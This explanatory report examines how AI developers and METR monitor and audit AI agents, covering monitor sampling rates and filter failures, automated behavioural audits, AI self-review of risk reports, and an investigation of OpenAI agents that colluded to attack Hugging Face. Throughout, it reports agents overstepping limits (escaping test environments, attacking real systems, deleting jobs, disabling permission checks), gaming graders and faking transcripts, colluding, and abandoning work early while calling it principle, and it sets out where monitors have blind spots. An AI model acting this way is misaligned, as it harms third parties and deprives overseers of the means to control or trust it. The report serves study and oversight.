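Anthropic also monitors its staff's AI agents mostly after the fact, an approach it calls offline monitoring. Its 2025 pilot risk report listed such a system for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By August 2026 it had two monitors. One, Claude Opus 4.6, read only what an agent had written, including its reasoning. The other, Claude Opus 4.8, also read the prompt the agent was responding to.

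*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives the share of each kind of internal traffic that the monitors read:

| Internal traffic | Monitor | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| Output with reasoning, from the most common agent software | Opus 4.6 | All |
| Other output with reasoning and signs of tool use | Opus 4.6 | 5% |
| Tool calls that might have a significant effect, from the most common coding-agent software | Opus 4.8 | 25% |
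| Other traffic through Anthropic's programming interface with signs of tool use | Opus 4.8 | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Opus 4.8 | 0.02%, not consistently |

Opus 4.8 also read everything that Opus 4.6 flagged. Anthropic left some non-coding use out of the system, though it kept logs of most of that use.

The 25 per cent sample can include actions from far more than 25 per cent of runs, because agents take many actions in one run. If a run contains ten significant tool calls and the system samples each one independently, it has a 94 per cent chance of reading at least one. At a rate of 0.2 per cent, the chance is 2 per cent. The cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all occurred in traffic it sampled at 0.2 per cent.

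A second stage removes common kinds of false alarm and summarises what remains, so that researchers can pick out the roughly 50 runs a week they read in full. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this stage cut false positives by a factor of about 185 but in two cases also discarded most of the real violations. He worries more about predictable losses than random ones. If the filter discards half of the real cases at random, and an agent misbehaves five times, at least one case will get through 97 per cent of the time. But if the filter always discards one kind of case, none of that kind will get through, however often the agent repeats it.

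### How Anthropic tested its monitors

Anthropic published its most detailed test results in April, for the version of the system that monitored Mythos Preview. Both monitors were then Opus 4.6. The monitor that saw prompts flagged all five transcripts of attacks that people staged in an internal exercise. It also flagged five of seven transcripts that Anthropic had selected for reckless behaviour or security risk, and about 1 per cent of ordinary internal traffic. The monitor that saw only output caught 96 per cent of attempts in one sabotage benchmark. It caught only 72 per cent of artificial examples of harmful reasoning, partly because it sometimes ignored a harmful action that the model had considered and then rejected.

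A staff member of METR, the independent evaluator, also spent three weeks trying to beat the system. The monitor caught 14 of 15 attacks written by models, but almost never caught the best strategy a person had devised. Anthropic thought its own models were unlikely to exploit the system's main weaknesses, because the models didn't name them when asked to guess. It acknowledged that its protection relied partly on keeping those weaknesses secret. METR found several new weaknesses, all less severe than the ones Anthropic already knew about while it was running the system.

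Anthropic tested the filtering stage on a much smaller scale. It inserted the five staged transcripts into a day's traffic, and the filter kept four. With so few cases, the filter's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 per cent to more than 99 per cent. Anthropic also said it regularly changed the filters without checking how many real violations the new versions would miss.

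Mythos Preview had already caused real losses on two occasions, when it accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs running on the company's computers. The monitor flagged the relevant exchanges both times, but neither case reached a researcher through the system, probably because the filter prioritised more dangerous kinds of behaviour. In DeAngelo's terms, the system discovered both breaches but failed to report them.

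Monitoring missed another deletion because it did not cover the employee involved, whose AI use Anthropic was also not logging. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Staff found out from the damage. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

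These gaps matter for Anthropic's wider safety case, because its August report uses monitoring as evidence that its models are safe. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that part of the argument is that a misbehaving model would probably try more than once, some attempts would fall within monitored traffic, and the monitors would catch at least one. The argument also assumes that models aren't good at hiding what they do. If so, finding no misconduct is evidence of good behaviour, but only where the models were monitored. Anthropic's models had reached real systems during outside evaluations, and the company didn't notice until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its records.

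At the end of August, Anthropic admitted that it had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact. It extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents and added a classifier that monitors evaluations as they run. If a model aggressively probes or tries to escape its environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

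It also found that when automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. A better monitor alone wouldn't have fixed this problem. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

### Asking the model about its own conversation

In self-assessment, the model that has just held a conversation rates how safe the conversation was. This takes less compute than running a separate classifier, which has to process the conversation from the beginning. The original model has already processed it, so the only extra computation is for a short question and answer.

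The method could work well as a first filter for a stronger classifier. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is harmful, and self-assessment flags 80 per cent of the harmful ones and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. The stronger classifier would then need to process only about 1 per cent of all conversations, although a fifth of the harmful ones would never reach it.

Self-assessment is better suited to catching misuse by users than misconduct by the model. If a user seeks help with a weapon, the model can report the attempt without revealing any wrongdoing of its own, though it may underrate the danger if the user has convinced it that the request is harmless. A model that has itself misbehaved may have a reason to hide it. Even an honest model judges its actions using the same context that led it to misbehave, a handicap that the fresh copies of Mythos 5 didn't have. Models may also judge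 an action more leniently when it appears to be their own.

### Who watches, who reads and who can check

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy for handling severe risks from its models, proposes automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning as an initial safeguard against models that might undermine human control. It adds that other measures may be necessary once models can reason effectively in ways that a monitor can't follow. The framework describes a plan and gives no coverage rates or test results, which OpenAI and Anthropic have given for their working systems.

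OpenAI and Anthropic chose different kinds of models as monitors. In March, OpenAI made one of its strongest models the main monitor and used older ones as additional checks. In August, Anthropic was still using Opus 4.6 to read the output of its much more capable Mythos models. A weaker monitor may be less likely to share a new model's hidden goals, but also less likely to understand its work. In both cases, the company that built the agent also built and instructed the monitor.

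The people who read the flags work for the same companies. At Anthropic, they are researchers who specialise in controlling AI systems, and they see only a tiny selection. At OpenAI, the most serious alerts go to the safety and security teams, but also to the research teams, whose work may have to stop. With the July monitor, users can let a paused session continue. They know best what they asked for, but they also want the task finished.

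Outsiders have had more documented access to Anthropic's system, mainly through METR's three weeks of testing. METR also used non-public material to review a different part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, on the dangers of automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the section didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk. Outside reviewers who get access can therefore disagree with the company publicly. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, had the power to request an outside review of the August report but, thezvi notes, hadn't used it. OpenAI said in August that it intended to involve external organisations as its approach developed.

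Anthropic describes its monitors' most serious known weaknesses only in unredacted versions of its reports. It has good reason to do this, because future models could learn about these weaknesses from a public document. But readers without access have to trust the company's judgment of how much the weaknesses matter.

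## How do AI companies use models to audit new models and safety reports?

A monitor can catch only what a model does in the course of its work. Before release, developers also want to know how a model would behave in situations that haven't come up, including rare and dangerous ones. Anthropic has Claude models create such situations and test new models in them. It has also used Claude to search its records after things went wrong and to check whether its safety reports match what its staff know.

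### How an automated behavioural audit works

In an automated behavioural audit, one AI model tries to provoke another into misbehaving, and a judge model scores what happens. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) describes this kind of audit in detail. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model.

The audit starts from a list of about 1,300 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. They cover attempts at misuse, chances for the model to do harm on its own initiative, routine requests, and odd situations that might bring out surprising behaviour. An investigator model turns each description into a live test. To test whether the model would help with fraud, for example, the investigator might invent an accounts department, write the instructions that department would give its AI assistant, and then play an employee who wants invoices backdated.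 If the model refuses, the investigator can rewind the conversation and try another approach. It can also make up results from simulated tools, or insert text as if the model had written it, to see whether the model continues in the same way. One investigation can contain dozens of conversations.

Some of the tests use real tools. The investigator can give the model an isolated computer with copies of Anthropic's code and start from the record of a real working session. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic added 23 scenarios based on real sessions that offered especially good opportunities to undermine the company or its safety work.

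The judge model scores the behaviour on several dozen dimensions, such as deceiving users or using tools recklessly. Two investigators, Claude Mythos Preview and a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without its safeguards, worked through the whole list, running about 2,600 investigations for each model tested. Anthropic expected the version without safeguards to be especially good at drawing out misuse. Opus 4.8 scored better than Opus 4.7 overall and matched or beat Mythos Preview on several measures, but it still occasionally helped simulated users who wanted to build biological or improvised weapons.

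The charts show average scores, which can hide rare but serious behaviour. If a model scored 1 in all but 26 investigations and 10, the worst possible score, in those 26, its average would be only 1.09, so someone has to look at individual cases too. Anthropic's experts spent more than a hundred hours on the whole alignment assessment and read hundreds or thousands of transcripts, out of the tens or hundreds of thousands that its targeted tests generated.

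Anthropic also had Opus 4.7 review the training of its successor, Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7 summarised several hundred thousand transcripts and rated each summary for surprising or worrying behaviour, and researchers then read some of the material. In about 0.1 per cent of training episodes, Opus 4.8 speculated about how to satisfy its grader in ways that departed from the point of the task. Anthropic called this the most concerning trend in the model's training.

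### What it means when two Claude models agree

Anthropic reports that the two investigators generally agreed. More specifically, it says that switching investigators never turned a significant result in favour of one model into a significant result against it. That would still be true if the investigators often disagreed about whether the models differed, for example if Mythos Preview found Opus 4.8 clearly more honest than Opus 4.7 and the other investigator found no difference.

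Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview were also among the models tested, so each investigator examined itself or a close variant. Their agreement suggests that they did not both strongly favour themselves. If they had, they would probably have ranked those two models in opposite orders on some measures.

The two investigators could agree and still share a bias, because both are Claude models, like the model they were testing. The judge may also be a Claude model. Anthropic doesn't name it, but according to captions in the card, both investigators also scored the investigations. Suppose that Opus 4.8 misbehaves in 4 per cent of situations of some kind and Opus 4.7 in 8 per cent, and that Claude investigators provoke the misbehaviour in only half of those cases. Both investigators would report rates of 2 and 4 per cent, which rank the models correctly but are half the true rates. Both also worked from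 the same list of scenarios, so their agreement isn't evidence that the list was complete.

Another weakness of tests written by an AI is that the model being tested may recognise them and behave better than usual. Anthropic asked Opus 4.8 to rate how likely various transcripts were to be tests rather than real use. The model easily told fully simulated sessions from real ones, but had more trouble with tests that continued a real session on an isolated computer. Anthropic found this concerning because it had put far more effort into making these tests realistic than it believes most others have. It suspects that AI-written text contains subtle clues in its style and plot that are hard to remove. Because Anthropic had asked the model to compare the transcripts, the result doesn't prove that it would have recognised a test unprompted.

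Models can also exploit the limits of an AI grader. In one internal session, a grader checking whether Opus 4.8 had finished a coding task read only the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript. Opus 4.8 opened the script behind the grader's messages and decided that the grader was wrong to reject its work. It then planned to stop writing the word "failed" and to produce enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of the grader's view. Anthropic's offline monitoring caught this, but a grader that saw only the end of the transcript might have missed it.

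### What the audits didn't predict

Anthropic admits that its audits before release did not reveal how badly its models would behave in the 2026 security incidents, when Claude models attacked real systems during exercises. The company had never tested its models on a security exercise that had signs of both simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope.

Anthropic has since built such a test. In it, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80 per cent of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved roughly 30 per cent of the time. The behaviour was easy to provoke once someone thought of the right scenario. Neither a more capable judge nor thousands more runs of the old scenarios would have helped find it. Anthropic has added tests of this kind to its pre-release checks, but expects that other gaps remain.

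### Searching the company's own records

The incidents were discovered in July 2026, when new monitoring showed that some test machines had live internet access. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the exercises had known this. Anthropic then had to find out what its models had done with that access, but there were far too many records for people to read.

Its hurried first search used AI agents, covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The fourth, from January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and was in transcripts that the search missed. The error seems to have been in collecting the transcripts, because nobody had a chance to judge the relevant ones that were left out.

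The second search was much broader, covering about 481 million transcripts. Anthropic included all transcripts from the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, as well as transcripts from many tests unrelated to security, from training environments, and from subagents (AI agents started by other agents). Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 per cent, that passed the first filter. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else of similar or greater severity.

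Finding all four incidents is only a small test of the search. A search that missed half of such incidents would find all four only about 6 per cent of the time, so the search is unlikely to be that poor. But one that missed a fifth would still find all four 41 per cent of the time. Anthropic also already knew about these incidents when it set up the search, and unknown ones might look different.

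After auditors find an incident, they still have to work out why it happened. In July, Anthropic said that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and said it shouldn't have based such strong claims on Claude's own statements. Its researchers had since rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript, changing the evidence it was given. Making it clearer that the setting was real didn't meaningfully change the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When researchers questioned Mythos 5 about the incident, it was more willing to admit possible harm if they told it that no outside observer would see its answers. An auditor who asks a model to explain its actions may therefore get different answers depending on who the model expects to see them.

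Anthropic ran another large search after discovering that its filters for biological weapons had been off for contractors. The Next Web reports that Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent in about 133 million exchanges and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff read the 62, plus 30 of the test transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is good evidence about the flagged transcripts, but estimating how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 missed would require people to read a sample of the unflagged ones.

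### Claude reviews a system card

Anthropic has also asked Claude to check what the company tells the public. Before publishing the Opus 4.8 system card, it had an instance of Mythos Preview review a near-final draft of the alignment section, which covers how closely the model's behaviour matches what its developer intends. The reviewer could direct subagents and read many of the company's channels on Slack, where nearly all the internal discussion of the assessment had taken place.

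Anthropic says it asked Claude to compare the draft with those discussions and look for material misrepresentations, missing concerns or other important failings, concentrating on larger issues rather than typos. It also asked Claude for a short opinion that the company could publish, without competitively sensitive information, details that might draw attention to ways of misusing the model, or claims the company couldn't back up. Anthropic stated in the prompt that it wanted to be as transparent as possible within those limits.

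Mythos Preview called the draft "broadly accurate and candid" and found no false statements and no sign of omissions in bad faith. It had three suggestions:

- The draft concluded that speculation about graders hadn't affected the model's outward behaviour. The reviewer wanted a clearer admission that no test looked specifically for a model gaming its training.
- Opus 4.8 sometimes stopped work early and presented this as a matter of principle, and there was some evidence from inside the model that it knew it was taking a shortcut. The reviewer wanted the draft to connect the two findings more explicitly.
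- One claim about transcripts from late in training needed checking against the version of the model that Anthropic was about to release.

Anthropic thought the review was broadly reasonable and agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of whether the model games its training. The published card still states that the trend "did not translate to more unwanted outward behavior". The reviewer's objection appears two pages later, and readers have to connect the two themselves.

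When it had no instructions about earlier reviews, Claude found information about the one it had written for the previous system card, for Opus 4.7, and produced a very similar review. Anthropic therefore added a note asking Claude to avoid earlier reviews and listing places where it might come across them. Without that note, a reader comparing the two cards might have mistaken two matching reviews for two separate findings. However, a reviewer that avoids old reviews can't easily check whether the company fixed the problems they raised.

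### Claude reviews the August risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic repeated the exercise for a more important document, a risk report assessing the danger from all its models together. The report raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web, Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, left out or redacted too much of what the company knew.

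The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review by Claude of the company's assessment of its models. The review took Claude 24 minutes, less time than most people would need to read the chapter, which is more than 60 pages long. Claude began by declaring a conflict of interest: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models." It then called the assessment candid and largely faithful, and made three criticisms.

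Claude's review found one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also noted that a mechanism for keeping certain material out of the training data had failed repeatedly, and that some evaluations had leaked into that data. A model that has trained on a test may pass it without behaving any better elsewhere. thezvi had a similar worry about how much the alignment tests could prove, and noted that Claude's review raised it too.

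Claude's last criticism was that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the alignment of the company's models. Claude argued that Anthropic could have published a more abstract version and that "the public record is poorer for its absence". Claude also disclosed that senior people had argued on both sides of the decision to raise the risk level.

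Anthropic printed the review and called the criticisms fair. It added that addressing the first two in more detail would have been worthwhile with more time. Anthropic set its own deadline, so this is a weak excuse. An outside auditor with the power to withhold approval could have insisted on the extra time.

### How METR's reviews compare

METR published two reviews of the same risk report on considerably different terms. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered the chapter that Claude had reviewed. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR made only minor changes after the company's feedback, without altering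 its conclusions.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in a heading of *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. Claude's criticisms were mostly about evidence and disclosure. The reviews differed because the reviewers had different material. METR's reviewers could test the argument, but they had no Slack messages or code that might show what the report left out. Claude had both, and it was instructed mainly to check whether the report was faithful to them.

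In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the risk of AI speeding up AI research. METR had read the private version of the report and extensive other internal data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

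Part of the problem was the wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In public, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below a factor of two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one leading indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was defensible, but it sounded more certain than the private one. Claude's instructions for reviewing the misalignment chapter covered this kind of gap, but the statement was in a different chapter, so it would be unfair to say Claude missed it.

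METR's November review grew out of a much larger investigation. METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly 1,100 hours of work, assuming a 40-hour week.

| | Claude | Jurkovic and colleagues | METR, November |
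|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter | Misalignment | Misalignment | Automated research |
| Access | Slack, documents and code | The internal report only | The private report and extensive internal data |
| Effort | 24 minutes | "Relatively lightweight" | Part of an investigation lasting over eleven weeks |
| Main result | Largely faithful, but too reassuring in places | Low risk, but doubts about the method | Low risk, but a warning threshold plausibly crossed |
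| Anthropic's power | Wrote the instructions and decided whether to publish | Could veto or redact | Could redact non-public information |

By November, Anthropic had less power over METR. On 15 October, it announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team had, and that it would not be able to veto publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026).

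Anthropic's power to redact still limited what readers could check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the November review, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its conclusions about risk freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it. That takes a lot of trust, because METR itself found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

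### Is self-review worth having?

A model can read most of a company's internal discussion in minutes, before publication, while there is still time to change the text. METR's reviews of the August report, by contrast, came out 67 and 83 days after it did. A company may also give its own model access to material it would hesitate to show outsiders. Self-review could improve what DeAngelo treats as the second half of an audit, the chance that a problem someone has already found gets reported.

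The published criticisms are evidence that the model does more than flatter the company. Anthropic had little to gain commercially from disclosing that its managers had disagreed about the risk level, or that its own reviewer had objected to a redaction. Employees might have found those things harder to say in public.

But comparing a report with internal discussions can't reveal a danger that nobody inside has noticed. Anthropic's February risk report overlooked the company's human feedback platforms, where the filters for biological weapons had been off since May 2025. If no one was discussing the problem, a reviewer reading Slack would probably have found the report faithful. Claude may also share blind spots with the models it assesses.

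A more practical objection is that the company controls the process. It writes the prompt, chooses what the reviewer can read and decides whether to publish the answer. It can also run the review again, which is hard to do with a human auditor. If Claude would raise a particular concern in 70 per cent of reviews, a company that ran ten separate reviews would have a 97 per cent chance of getting at least one without it, and could publish that one without disclosing the others. There is no sign that Anthropic has done this. It did run the Opus 4.8 review more than once, but it had a good reason, because Claude had been copying, and it told readers about the reruns.

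Outside criticism has also had more visible effects than Claude's. METR found that the February report didn't adequately support its claim about automated research. In an updated review published in May 2026, METR said it expected Anthropic to make changes in the public version of the report. When Claude criticised the August report, Anthropic agreed with the criticisms but published the report without fully addressing them.

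METR also has ties to Anthropic. It took no payment for the November work, but it needed Anthropic's permission to see the evidence. Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic also gave METR free tokens, the units companies use to measure model usage, and that METR used them mostly for data analysis. So even the human review depended partly on AI provided by the company under review.

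## What happened when outside investigators relied on the company's own model?

METR had relied on a company's model far more heavily in August 2026, when it investigated how OpenAI's AI agents came to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack began during a July test in which OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with a benchmark called ExploitGym. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access, but about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack that reached some of Hugging Face's private data and production systems. Many had impossible tasks and were trying to learn from Hugging Face's systems how the scoring program worked, so that they could cheat it. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. About 5 per cent of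 the activity came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that the investigators later used for most of their analysis.

### Why OpenAI's safeguards didn't stop the attack

As OpenAI explained in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its chain-of-thought monitors raised no alarm because they weren't running on these evaluations. OpenAI had also left off safeguards it uses in its products, to measure the most its models could do. It later found that the instructions and surrounding software in its products could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

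People also had chances to intervene. The technical report OpenAI published with its summary describes warnings going back to May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' activity knocked out the internal service that hosted the board. OpenAI revoked their access and repaired the service, but the leaders in charge of the response didn't know about the board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day.

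OpenAI noticed further suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion, and connected the two a day later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a company that missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. A better monitor could help with missed signs, but it would have added little on 27 June, when staff had an accurate alert and had traced it to the right place. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run and when staff must escalate a concern.

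OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour in old records, so a test on those records probably overstates how well they work. The outside investigators didn't check the claim, because the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside their scope.

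### The terms of the investigation

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and was on contract to METR for the investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

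The investigators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, mostly about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they collaborated or hid their actions. OpenAI added a question about whether the benchmark had contributed. It also set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message boards in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's systems. The investigators were not to assess how the behaviour had developed in training, how far the security breach went, or how well OpenAI was handling its inquiry.

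The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly or question the research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had locked away. They could request data and talk to staff, and they spoke with nine researchers in some depth. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen this way would contain too many attackers and too few agents that had only used the message board. After the investigators pointed out gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the board. They already had some of these transcripts.

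The investigators ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, including the chain of thought, and a copy of the main board with more than 70,000 messages and files. To see how much was missing from the transcripts, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board, although many transcripts had small gaps.

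METR took no payment, but it accepted free credits for OpenAI's models and used about $400,000 worth. It couldn't spend the credits on salaries or rent, so they were a weaker inducement than cash. But OpenAI also supplied the evidence, the model used to analyze it, and permission to use the model for that purpose. It raised the investigators' usage limit for Sol from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. When safety filters designed to stop hacking interfered with the analysis, OpenAI gave the investigators a version of Sol without those filters.

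OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the scope and broad terms of the work. The investigators' private report had more than a hundred verbatim extracts from the agents' chain of thought. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public report, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures and some background on how the research model was trained and used. The investigators stated at the top of the public report that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. Readers can't verify that statement, but they know more than they would if the redactions had not been disclosed.

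OpenAI's feedback covered more than confidentiality, and the investigators changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response. They also disclosed that some of their decisions about drafting and redaction were affected by knowing that a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They stood by their substantive claims. Unlike Gujarat's auditors, the METR team had no fee to protect, but it did want companies to keep allowing investigations like this one.

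### Why they needed Sol, and where it failed

The investigators couldn't have read all the evidence themselves. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. A person would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. In six ten-hour days, three people could have read three or four transcripts of that length, out of 1,300.

The investigators therefore had Sol agents search the transcripts, sort the messages and pick out a small number of extracts for them to read. These AI analysts often directed large groups of other agents. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and didn't always highlight the most important findings. The investigators checked what they could, but an extract usually made little sense without a lot of surrounding context, so they had to accept much of what the AI analysts told them.

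Some of the resulting errors lasted a while. One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts and reported them. Until their third visit, the investigators themselves thought that "PHASEONE", which appeared all over the message board, referred to a stage of a project, when it was part of an agent's name. They expected that other errors remained. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* from May 2026, which they cite, had already found that AI agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human experts.

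The investigators also worried that Sol's choice of episodes and its summaries might be biased, because Sol often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one episode, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The AI analyst's write-up didn't make clear that the agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had another AI analyst review the episode, it suggested that the first might have made the conduct sound too serious. It reasoned that the agent had approval from the message board (which came from other agents) and, as far as the agent knew, might have had the repository owner's approval too.

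A second opinion from the same model therefore made the account less accurate. In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, fresh copies of Mythos 5 judged the evidence better than the original had. The results may differ because those copies saw only the tool outputs, while the Sol analysts read the agents' reasoning along with their actions. One episode can't show whether Sol was lenient because it had just read a justification or because it would have reasoned the same way itself. Most of the agents in the attack weren't Sol, although Sol had produced 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in the larger set.

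The investigators had no reliable protection against deliberate deception either. Sol had worked with other agents on things it knew were outside its task, and the investigators thought reading about so much collusion might make it more likely to collude. They didn't notice Sol lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

Better prompts reduced some of these problems, but the investigators still thought that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors and written much more useful reports. They also judged that, without AI, a similar investigation would have been infeasible in the time available. Three people reading four transcripts would have described those four very well but would probably have missed how hundreds of agents had worked together.

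### Which findings are most secure?

Some of the investigators' findings depend on Sol more than others. The number of entries on the message board comes directly from the data, and sorting those entries into messages and files takes little judgement. But estimates of what the messages were about depend on Sol's classifications, which were sometimes unreliable. Sol had so much trouble distinguishing attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs that the investigators combined the two categories. Estimates also depended on the criteria used. The investigators reported that at least 20 per cent of agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but earlier estimates with looser criteria were about 50 per cent.

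Accounts of what the agents intended are the least reliable. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, says agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. He gives a malicious code change with a misleading description as a representative example of the worst cases the investigators found. This appears to be the stolen-credentials episode, which two AI analysts described too favorably. If Sol also described similar episodes too favorably, a search that relied on it would have found too few of them.

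The agents may also have altered the evidence. They expected an AI model to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they worked on ways to make the transcripts misleading, and learned to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents said they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI's version of the test never used a model to read the transcripts. But a few weeks later the investigators used Sol to read them, and the agents had been trying to fool that kind of reader.

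| Question | What the investigators observed | What they couldn't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Did agents falsify their transcripts? | At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, had faked results in places, all from small and obvious tests | Subtler faking, or successful deletion of earlier records |
| Did agents alter the message board? | Attempts to edit or delete messages, but none that succeeded | Changes made on 19 July, after agents had gained control of the underlying systems and before OpenAI copied the board |
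| Which models took part? | The research model for about 95 per cent of the activity and Sol for about 5 per cent | A small contribution from other models |
| Did Sol mislead the investigators? | Mistakes and overly charitable summaries | Lies, or a deliberately misleading picture |

The count of 96 is a minimum, because the search missed some cases, including one by the agent that founded the main board. The investigators thought it missed them mostly because the faking was complex, often happening in background processes that were hard for Sol to follow. They considered large-scale faking unlikely, since they would have expected to see some moderately sophisticated attempts as well.

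OpenAI's technical report is more reassuring on this point. It states that no attempt the company observed had affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. But METR's team found faked results in the transcripts OpenAI had given it. Both could be right if the graders and monitors use a different record, but then an outside investigator would want that record too.

### Testing AI auditors against human judgement

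The investigation prompted the political scientists Andy Hall and Dan Thompson to test how well AI models read such records. Their 2026 paper, *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, used transcripts that METR had released a year earlier, after human reviewers had labelled them for misbehaviour. They looked at reward hacking, where an agent cheats to get a better score, and sandbagging, where it hides its abilities by doing badly on purpose.

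When METR (2025) first tested AI monitors on this collection, the best ones gave a reward-hacking run a higher suspicion score than a clean run 96 per cent of the time. For sandbagging, the figure was 91 per cent. Lowering the score threshold for flagging a run catches more misbehaviour but also flags more clean runs. At a threshold that flagged 5 per cent of clean runs, the best monitors caught 80 to 90 per cent of the misbehaviour.

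Hall and Thompson repeated the test with GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had also used, and with the newer GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same false-positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80 per cent of the sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports detection rates of 98 per cent for reward hacking with GPT-5 and 71 to 81 per cent for sandbagging.

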